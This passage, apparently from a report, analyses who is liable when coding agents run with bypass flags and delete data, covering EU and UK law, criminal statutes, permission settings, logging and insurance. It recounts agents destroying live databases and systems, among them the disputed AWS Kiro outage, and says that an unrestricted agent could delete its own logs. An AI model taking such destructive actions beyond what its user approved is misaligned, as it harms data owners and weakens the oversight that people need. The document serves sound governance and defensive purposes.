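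In the UK, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires clauses that exclude liability for negligence to be reasonable, and the business relying on the clause has to show that it is. The Act covers many contracts between companies, including those on one side's standard terms, but it may not apply where foreign law governs the contract.

UK consumers have stronger rights. Under section 46 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a trader must repair or pay for damage that its digital content causes to a consumer's device or other digital content, if reasonable care and skill would have prevented the damage. A term that removes this right binds the consumer only if it is fair. If a court treats a coding agent as digital content, a hobbyist whose photographs it deletes could have a claim despite the vendor's terms. The hobbyist would still have to show that the vendor failed to take reasonable care,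 which is harder if they turned off the permission checks themselves.

### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, including software, whether it runs on the customer's machine or over the internet. A company that develops an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it as part of a business.

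#### Who can claim, and for what

Only natural persons, meaning human beings, have a right to compensation under the directive, so the album company and Maya's employer cannot use it to claim for any of their losses. The directive also excludes property used only for work, and data used for professional purposes even if it has personal uses too. It therefore covers a laptop that Maya uses both at home and at work, but not a file she uses for both. Most of what a coding agent can destroy at work is professional data, so the directive will leave most workplace losses uncompensated.

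The families are the best candidates for a claim because they are natural persons and the directive gives deleted files as an example of destroyed data. However, the directive excludes data "used for professional purposes" without specifying whose purposes count, and the album company was using the families' private photographs in its business. A court could apply the exclusion only to data the families themselves used professionally, which would fit the aim of protecting private individuals, or to any data that a business was using.

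Their compensation might also be modest. A family that can recover the files for free, for example from a backup, has no material loss. Permanently lost pictures have little market value, and damages for distress depend on national law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation may offer another route, because it counts accidental destruction of personal data as a breach and allows claims against organisations that broke its rules. The directive does not affect those claims.

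#### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts look at the product's presentation and its reasonably foreseeable use, among other things. The vendor would argue that the public can't expect safety from a mode with "dangerously" in its name.

The directive's introductory provisions weaken that answer. Under them, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. One of their examples is a machine operator who loses concentration, which closely resembles approval fatigue. If the mode is common in a vendor's own usage data, as it is in Anthropic's, the vendor can hardly call its use unforeseeable. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for harm from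 that behaviour.

An agent with a bypass flag is not necessarily defective. A court could decide that the public expects professional tools to have dangerous settings, or that the foreseeable use of the flag is inside a container. Under the directive, a product is also not defective merely because a better one exists, so the availability of auto mode is not enough to prove the families' case.

The families would have to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them. Once they show that their claim is plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. This could include unpublished figures, such as how often sessions in bypass mode end in severe harm. If the vendor does not comply, the court presumes a defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the families need only show that a defect, or its connection with the damage, is likely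 for the court to presume it. The vendor can try to rebut each presumption.

#### Whose fault reduces the claim

Maya's choice to use the flag matters less once a court has found a defect. Under the directive, the manufacturer owes the victim the same amount even if a third party contributed to the damage. Maya is a third party to the families' claim, so the vendor would owe them full compensation even if her use of the flag helped cause the loss. The vendor could then try to recover part of that compensation from her or her employer, if national law allows.

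If the agent had deleted Maya's own family photographs, she would be the injured person, and a court could reduce or refuse her compensation because of her own fault, such as turning on the bypass flag on a laptop with no backup. The directive does not allow a contract or a national law to exclude or cap liability to the injured person, so a $100 limit in the vendor's contract would have no effect on a claim that otherwise succeeds.

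#### When the new rules begin to apply

An EU directive takes effect through national laws, and a private claimant generally cannot rely on it directly against a company. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that in June 2026 only Hungary had adopted a law implementing the directive. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline.

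It is also unclear when a coding agent that changes every week counts as reaching the market. The old rules still apply to a product first supplied before the cut-off date. A substantial modification after that date makes it a new product, but a routine update does not. Where no safety rule sets a different test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also adds to or changes the danger. A release that let the bypass flag skip more checks might qualify, but lawyers could disagree over which releases do.

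The UK has not changed its law. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed on 8 October 2026 that software and AI systems should count as products. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and it expects to report in late 2027 (Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”*, 2026).

The EU has no common AI rules for claims that depend on fault. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in the second half of 2025, leaving such claims to national law (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). The EU AI Act's human-oversight duties rarely apply to coding agents, because they cover only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and the Act does not list ordinary software development as high-risk.

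### When damage becomes a crime

Deleting a company's data can be a crime, but computer-misuse laws are aimed mainly at people who enter or damage systems without permission. Whether Maya committed a crime therefore depends more on what she intended and knew than on how much the agent destroyed.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has three offences of causing damage, which includes making data unavailable:

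- Knowingly sending a command and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorisation.
- Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage.
- Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss, even without recklessness.

Maya did not intend any damage, so the offence of intentional damage does not apply. The other two offences require intentional access without authorisation, and she was allowed to use the hosting account. Her use of the bypass flag may be good evidence of recklessness, since she could see the danger from its name, but recklessness is not enough when the access was authorised.

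The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 comes closer to covering Maya. Under section 3, a person commits an offence by doing an act in relation to a computer that they know is unauthorised, if they intend to impair the computer or its data or are reckless about impairing it. Causing an act counts as doing it. The album company had consented to repairs, not deletion, so a prosecutor could call the deletion unauthorised. English criminal law treats people as reckless if they know of a risk and unreasonably take it, and the vendor's warning would help show that Maya knew of the risk. But she must also have known that the act was unauthorised when it happened, and she did not know that the agent was deleting the live system.

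The answer changes if Maya tells the agent to use a colleague's administrator token that she knows is off limits, because she has then chosen unauthorised access. If the agent wipes the live system, the US offence of reckless damage and the UK offence could both apply, and turning off the prompts would support the case that she was reckless. If the agent finds and uses such a token by itself, a prosecutor would have trouble showing that she intended the access. An instruction like "use any credentials you can find" would make her intent much easier to show.

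The US act also allows civil claims, usually where losses reach $5,000 in a year. The album company would still have to prove a violation of the act. It could not sue the vendor under the act for poor design, because the act bars claims over negligent software design.

### The lack of rulings

No reported ruling from 2026 appears to decide who pays when a coding agent deletes someone's data, with or without a bypass flag. Lawyers have to reason from cases about buses, barges and furnaces, and from one tribunal decision about an airline's chatbot.

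Live Science reported no lawsuit over the PocketOS deletion in April, which had looked like a possible test case because it involved a customer, a hosting company, the maker of the coding agent and the maker of the model. The recovery of the data also greatly reduced the losses anyone could sue over.

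## How organisations control the flags and assign responsibility

Employers are usually liable for damage their employees do at work, so they have good reason to decide how their programmers run coding agents. An organisation can restrict permission modes, limit the credentials an agent can access and keep records of what agents do.

### What administrators can enforce

Administrators can install managed settings, which take precedence over a user's own settings files. In Claude Code, setting a managed default is much weaker than blocking a mode. A default only determines the mode in which a session starts, and start-up options take priority over settings files, so an employee can override a managed default of Manual by typing `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Under the HIPAA configuration, for example, sessions start in Manual mode by default, but according to Anthropic, `bypassPermissions`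 stays available. A block makes the mode unavailable however the employee requests it.

Administrators can also turn off auto mode by setting `disableAutoMode` to `disable`. In current versions, sessions already running in auto mode leave it when they receive the new setting. An organisation that blocks both modes must again rely on people to read permission prompts, and its programmers may respond by writing broad allow rules. Administrators can prevent this by making Claude Code ignore user and project permission rules, but that also discards any useful deny rules among them.

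In Codex, administrators can list the approval policies and sandbox modes that employees may use. `--yolo` needs full access to the machine, so administrators can block it by leaving `danger-full-access` off the list. Unattended jobs can still use the `never` approval policy inside the sandbox.

Another Codex setting, `allowed_approvals_reviewers`, controls whether approval requests can go to the user, to Auto-review or to either. Enterprises can also replace the part of Auto-review's policy that describes their environment, and their version takes priority over anything a user writes locally. Whoever writes the enterprise version shares responsibility for what Auto-review approves. If they describe a live database as a test system, Auto-review may let an agent delete it.

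### Where enforcement stops

Managed settings work only where administrators have installed them. A freelancer's laptop may have none, and an employee with administrator rights may be able to remove them. A settings file on a laptop also has no effect inside a container unless someone copies it there.

Automated build systems, which test and release software, are easy to overlook, but they may hold the credentials for changing the live product. If an overnight job keeps failing because nobody is there to approve its tool calls, an engineer may add the bypass flag to get it working. It is safer to run the job in `dontAsk` mode with allow rules for the few commands it needs. Build systems often start each job on a fresh machine, so the organisation can also include its managed settings in the image from which each machine starts.

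Blocking the bypass flag in Claude Code has no effect on Cursor, or on a homemade script that passes a model's output straight to the shell. Some protections also depend on outside suppliers. For example, Codex always requires approval for a connected service's tool if the tool's description marks it as destructive, but the service's maker has to supply that label.

### Responsibility follows access

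A permission setting affects when an agent can use a credential, but the person who issues the credential decides what it can do. In the invented case of Maya, somebody had given her a token that could delete the album company's live system, and no permission mode on her laptop could remove that ability from the token.

A token issued years ago to a careful engineer becomes available to an agent when the engineer installs one on the same machine, even if the issuer never considered agents. An organisation that adopts coding agents therefore needs to review the credentials already in use as well as any it issues later.

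*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Alexey Grigorev accepted the blame for both an AI agent's access and how that access was used. He was using Claude Code to update a website when a setup mistake on his new laptop made the automation treat real systems as safe to delete. The agent destroyed the live site, including a database with years of course data, which Grigorev later restored with help from Amazon's support staff. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it both make and carry out the changes.

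In a larger organisation, different people usually issue the tokens and decide whether agents run without permission prompts. The issuer's mistake does not excuse a user who knew what the token could do and still ran an agent without prompts where it could reach the token. But users often don't know what a token can do, as happened at PocketOS.

### Dividing the duties

Each duty should belong to someone with the authority and knowledge to carry it out. In Maya's firm, the division could look like this:

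| Role | Duty | Example |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| User | Choose a mode that suits the task and the machine, and report mistakes promptly | Maya checks which systems her laptop can reach before turning off the prompts |
| Team lead | Decide which work agents can do unattended, and allow time to do it safely | The lead postpones the repair until a separate test copy is ready |
| Platform team | Supply working sandboxes, narrow credentials and tested backups | The team gives Maya a token that reaches only the test copy |
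| Security team | Enforce the policy, approve exceptions and protect the logs | The team blocks `bypassPermissions` on laptops and permits it in approved containers |

Claude Code ignores the `auto` and `bypassPermissions` permission modes when they are set in a project's settings file. The Visual Studio Code extension does not read any starting mode from project settings. A team lead who wants a dependable default would need the platform or security team to set it.

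Exceptions also need an owner. If the security team lets one build job use a bypass flag, it should record who requested the exception, what the job can reach and when the exception ends. Otherwise the flag may stay in the script long after the person who requested it has left. In a small company, one programmer may hold all four roles, but listing the duties still helps show which ones nobody is doing.

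### Records that can reconstruct an action

To work out how an agent came to delete something, an investigator needs to know the permission mode, who or what approved the call, the exact command and the credential it used.

The log should record the mode for each tool call, because a user can change modes during a session. It should also include the program's version, since vendors have changed what the modes permit. The approver may be a person, a stored rule, an automated reviewer or nobody. If a rule approved the call, the investigator also needs to know who wrote the rule and when.

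A command's text may show little about what it did, so the log should also include the values of any variables in the command and a copy of any script it ran. The log should store an identifier for the credential, not the secret itself, and record the rights the credential carried at the time. Someone may narrow those rights straight after the accident, which would make the original access look more sensible than it was.

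Suppose the log shows that Maya's session was in `bypassPermissions`, nobody approved the deletion, and the command named the live system. Suppose the credential record also shows that the platform team had issued one token for both the live system and the test copy. Maya and the platform team then share responsibility, but investigators who checked only the log would blame Maya alone.

The organisation should store these logs where the agent cannot change them, because an agent running without limits on a laptop can delete any file on it, including the logs. The organisation should also restrict who can read the logs, because commands sometimes contain passwords or customers' data.

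### When the agent acts as its user

Coding agents usually work through the user's own accounts, so a hosting company's log would record the delete command under Maya's name whether she or her agent issued it.

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a web gateway through which scientists use coding agents to build and run large computations on shared research computers. When a scientist logs in with a university or laboratory account, the gateway starts a separate environment for them and creates a fresh token for the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to computers. The gateway deliberately runs every process in that environment, including the agent, under the scientist's identity. The agent has no shared account and no rights that the scientist lacks.

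By default, the agent can edit files in the scientist's project and data folders without asking. It must ask before writing elsewhere in the scientist's home directory, because changes there could alter its own permissions. It must also ask before submitting a computation, even if the scientist has turned off confirmation for routine shell commands. The researchers have not moved any type of action to their "autopilot" level, where the agent acts without confirmation, because they first want evidence that it can act reliably without human correction.

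One test ran a computation that reconstructs the Event Horizon Telescope's image of a black hole. Two runs failed because three of the four software containers were missing. With the user's approval, the agent rebuilt them and resubmitted the work, and all 55 jobs succeeded. The scheduler recorded those jobs under the user's identity.

This design ensures that every job can be traced to an accountable person, and it prevents people from using the agent to get around their own limits. But the scheduler and the audit trail treat a job submitted by the agent like any other job from that user. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the agent's own records, which may lack detail. PegasusAI Studio always keeps usage figures, such as how long tool calls took, but it keeps the text of shell commands only if the user has opted in. This protects researchers' privacy but can leave an investigator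 without the most useful evidence. The case studies describe successful repairs, mostly by people who already knew the system, so they do not show whether its records could settle a dispute over a harmful action.

An organisation could instead give the agent its own identity, linked to the user's. OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access, has an extension that lets a token identify both the user and the program acting for them. The hosting company's log could then record that an agent had deleted the system on Maya's behalf. The service has to support such tokens, and the agent's rights should stay within the user's, as they do in PegasusAI Studio.

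### The AWS outage of December 2025

Much of the argument over Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, depends on records the public cannot see. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, let Kiro change a live system, and an outage followed. The Financial Times reported this in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* covers that report and the company's replies, and Amazon also published its own statement.

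| Point | Employees' account in the Financial Times | Amazon's account |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Cause | Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" | Misconfigured access controls, which Amazon calls user error |
| Scale | A 13-hour interruption | A brief event affecting one cost-reporting service in one region |
| Approval | The engineers did not need a second person's approval | Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
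| Second incident | Another outage involved Amazon Q Developer, an older coding tool | No second event affected AWS |

Calling the outage user error leaves open who made the error. An AWS spokesperson told the technology news site The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". If another team had configured that role, the engineer was using access that somebody else should have limited. Amazon also argued that the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action. That is true of the excessive access, which made the deletion possible but does not explain why the agent would delete the environment. According to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted it.

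Blaming the AI overlooks the people who gave it the opportunity to act. Employees told the Financial Times that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions as the engineer. The published accounts do not establish whether Kiro asked for approval before deleting the environment. If Kiro was using its default setting, which is to ask, somebody presumably approved the deletion. Otherwise, somebody had configured it not to ask. A record of the permission mode and any approver would show which mistake occurred.

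Each side has reasons to favour its version. Amazon employs the engineer and sells Kiro, so blaming "user error" protects its product. The employees spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot check what they saw.

After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production (live) systems. The Decoder considers this hard to reconcile with a simple user error. A company can sensibly add a safeguard after one person's mistake, but the change shows that AWS had let one engineer, with or without an agent, do too much alone. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally should not be able to run commands in production. The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

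A separate dispute followed in March 2026, after Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. If Amazon's account is right, a permission prompt on the agent could not have helped, because a person made the change. Fortune (2026) described a reported plan to require more senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements.

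### How named companies set their defaults

The most detailed accounts of company practice come from vendors, who choose which customers to feature. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes three companies that use auto mode for everyday work but add their own limits.

Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, considered it too dangerous, for security and legal reasons, to let engineers skip permissions outright. Before auto mode existed, one engineer built a substitute. It sent each action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and passed sensitive ones to a person through the messaging service Slack. Nuro's engineers now use auto mode with deny rules for the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletion.

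Gusto, the payroll company, routes agents' calls to connected services through a proxy that restricts which tools the agents can use. By Gusto's own analysis, auto mode has blocked something in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. For sensitive work on live infrastructure, Chad Kunsman, one of its cloud engineers, switches from auto mode to `acceptEdits` and checks the tool calls himself, although some calls in that mode run without a prompt.

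Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 employees, including those outside engineering. Its platform engineering manager says the company is confident doing this because it has standard workflows and central monitoring, and that it would be "very dangerous" to let everyone build their own workflows without monitoring. He has also configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

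*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes a more limited use of an agent by Amazon's Kiro team. When an alarm goes off, the agent investigates the cause and recommends a response, and an engineer decides what to do. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read information, and the team can put controls on the rest. An agent with this job has little need for credentials that can delete anything.

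These accounts give no accident rates, so they cannot show which arrangement is safest. But all four teams give the agent more freedom for some kinds of action than for others, which a single bypass flag cannot do.

### What insurance covers

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from some policies. Verisk, which drafts standard insurance forms in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers can add them to general liability policies, which cover injury to other people and damage to their property. The exclusions change little when an AI tool deletes a database, because the standard form already excludes the loss of electronic data.

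Professional liability insurance matters more to Maya's employer, because it covers customers' claims over faulty work. The US insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broad exclusion for these policies for claims arising from the use of AI. If the employer's policy included that exclusion, it probably wouldn't cover the album company's claim, whichever permission mode Maya had used.

Cyber insurance can pay to restore data and replace lost income, but some policies cover only attacks. Covering an agent's mistake requires a policy that also includes accidental system failures.

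In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a specialist AI policy for claims over tools that perform worse than expected. The policy could cover a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but it might not cover a coding agent that deletes one database if the agent's overall performance hasn't declined.

Inaccurate statements to an insurer can also put an organisation's cover at risk. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel a customer's cyber policy, alleging that the customer had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, an extra check at login. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Before telling an insurer that it blocks bypass flags, an organisation should check that the block also covers its build systems.

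### Users' choices and managers' demands

Kunsman argues that responsibility lies with the individual user, writing, "Ultimately, you’re still responsible for what happens." The user knows the task, chooses the mode and can stop the agent. If nobody held users to account for their settings, careless programmers would enjoy the convenience while careful ones worked more slowly. Wu and colleagues found that the autonomy people gave agents varied more between developers than between activities, so personal habit seems to matter a great deal.

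A manager can make a risky habit the easiest way for a programmer to keep their job. AWS employees questioned the company's push for AI coding, and Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that the company wants 80% of its developers to use such tools every week. An analyst told TechTarget that developers under pressure to deliver faster give AI "a bit too much latitude". David Loker of the code-review company CodeRabbit told Nolan that extra output is easy to measure, but its later consequences are not. A manager who rewards finished features and ignores the time others spend repairing them encourages programmers to take risks.

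Programmers can, however, meet a target for using AI without turning off the prompts, by using auto mode or a container. The manager's share of the fault therefore depends on whether the team could realistically do its work within the approved limits. If Maya had a working test environment and ignored it to save ten minutes, most of the fault for using the flag is hers. If she had asked for one, been told to wait and still had to finish by Friday, her manager bears much of the fault, even if company policy banned the flag.

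Safety specialists in aviation and medicine use a similar approach called just culture. They distinguish honest mistakes from risky shortcuts that have become normal, and reserve punishment mainly for recklessness. If a whole team uses a bypass flag with its lead's knowledge, disciplining only the person whose agent deleted something leaves the habit in place and gives everyone else a reason to hide which mode they were using.
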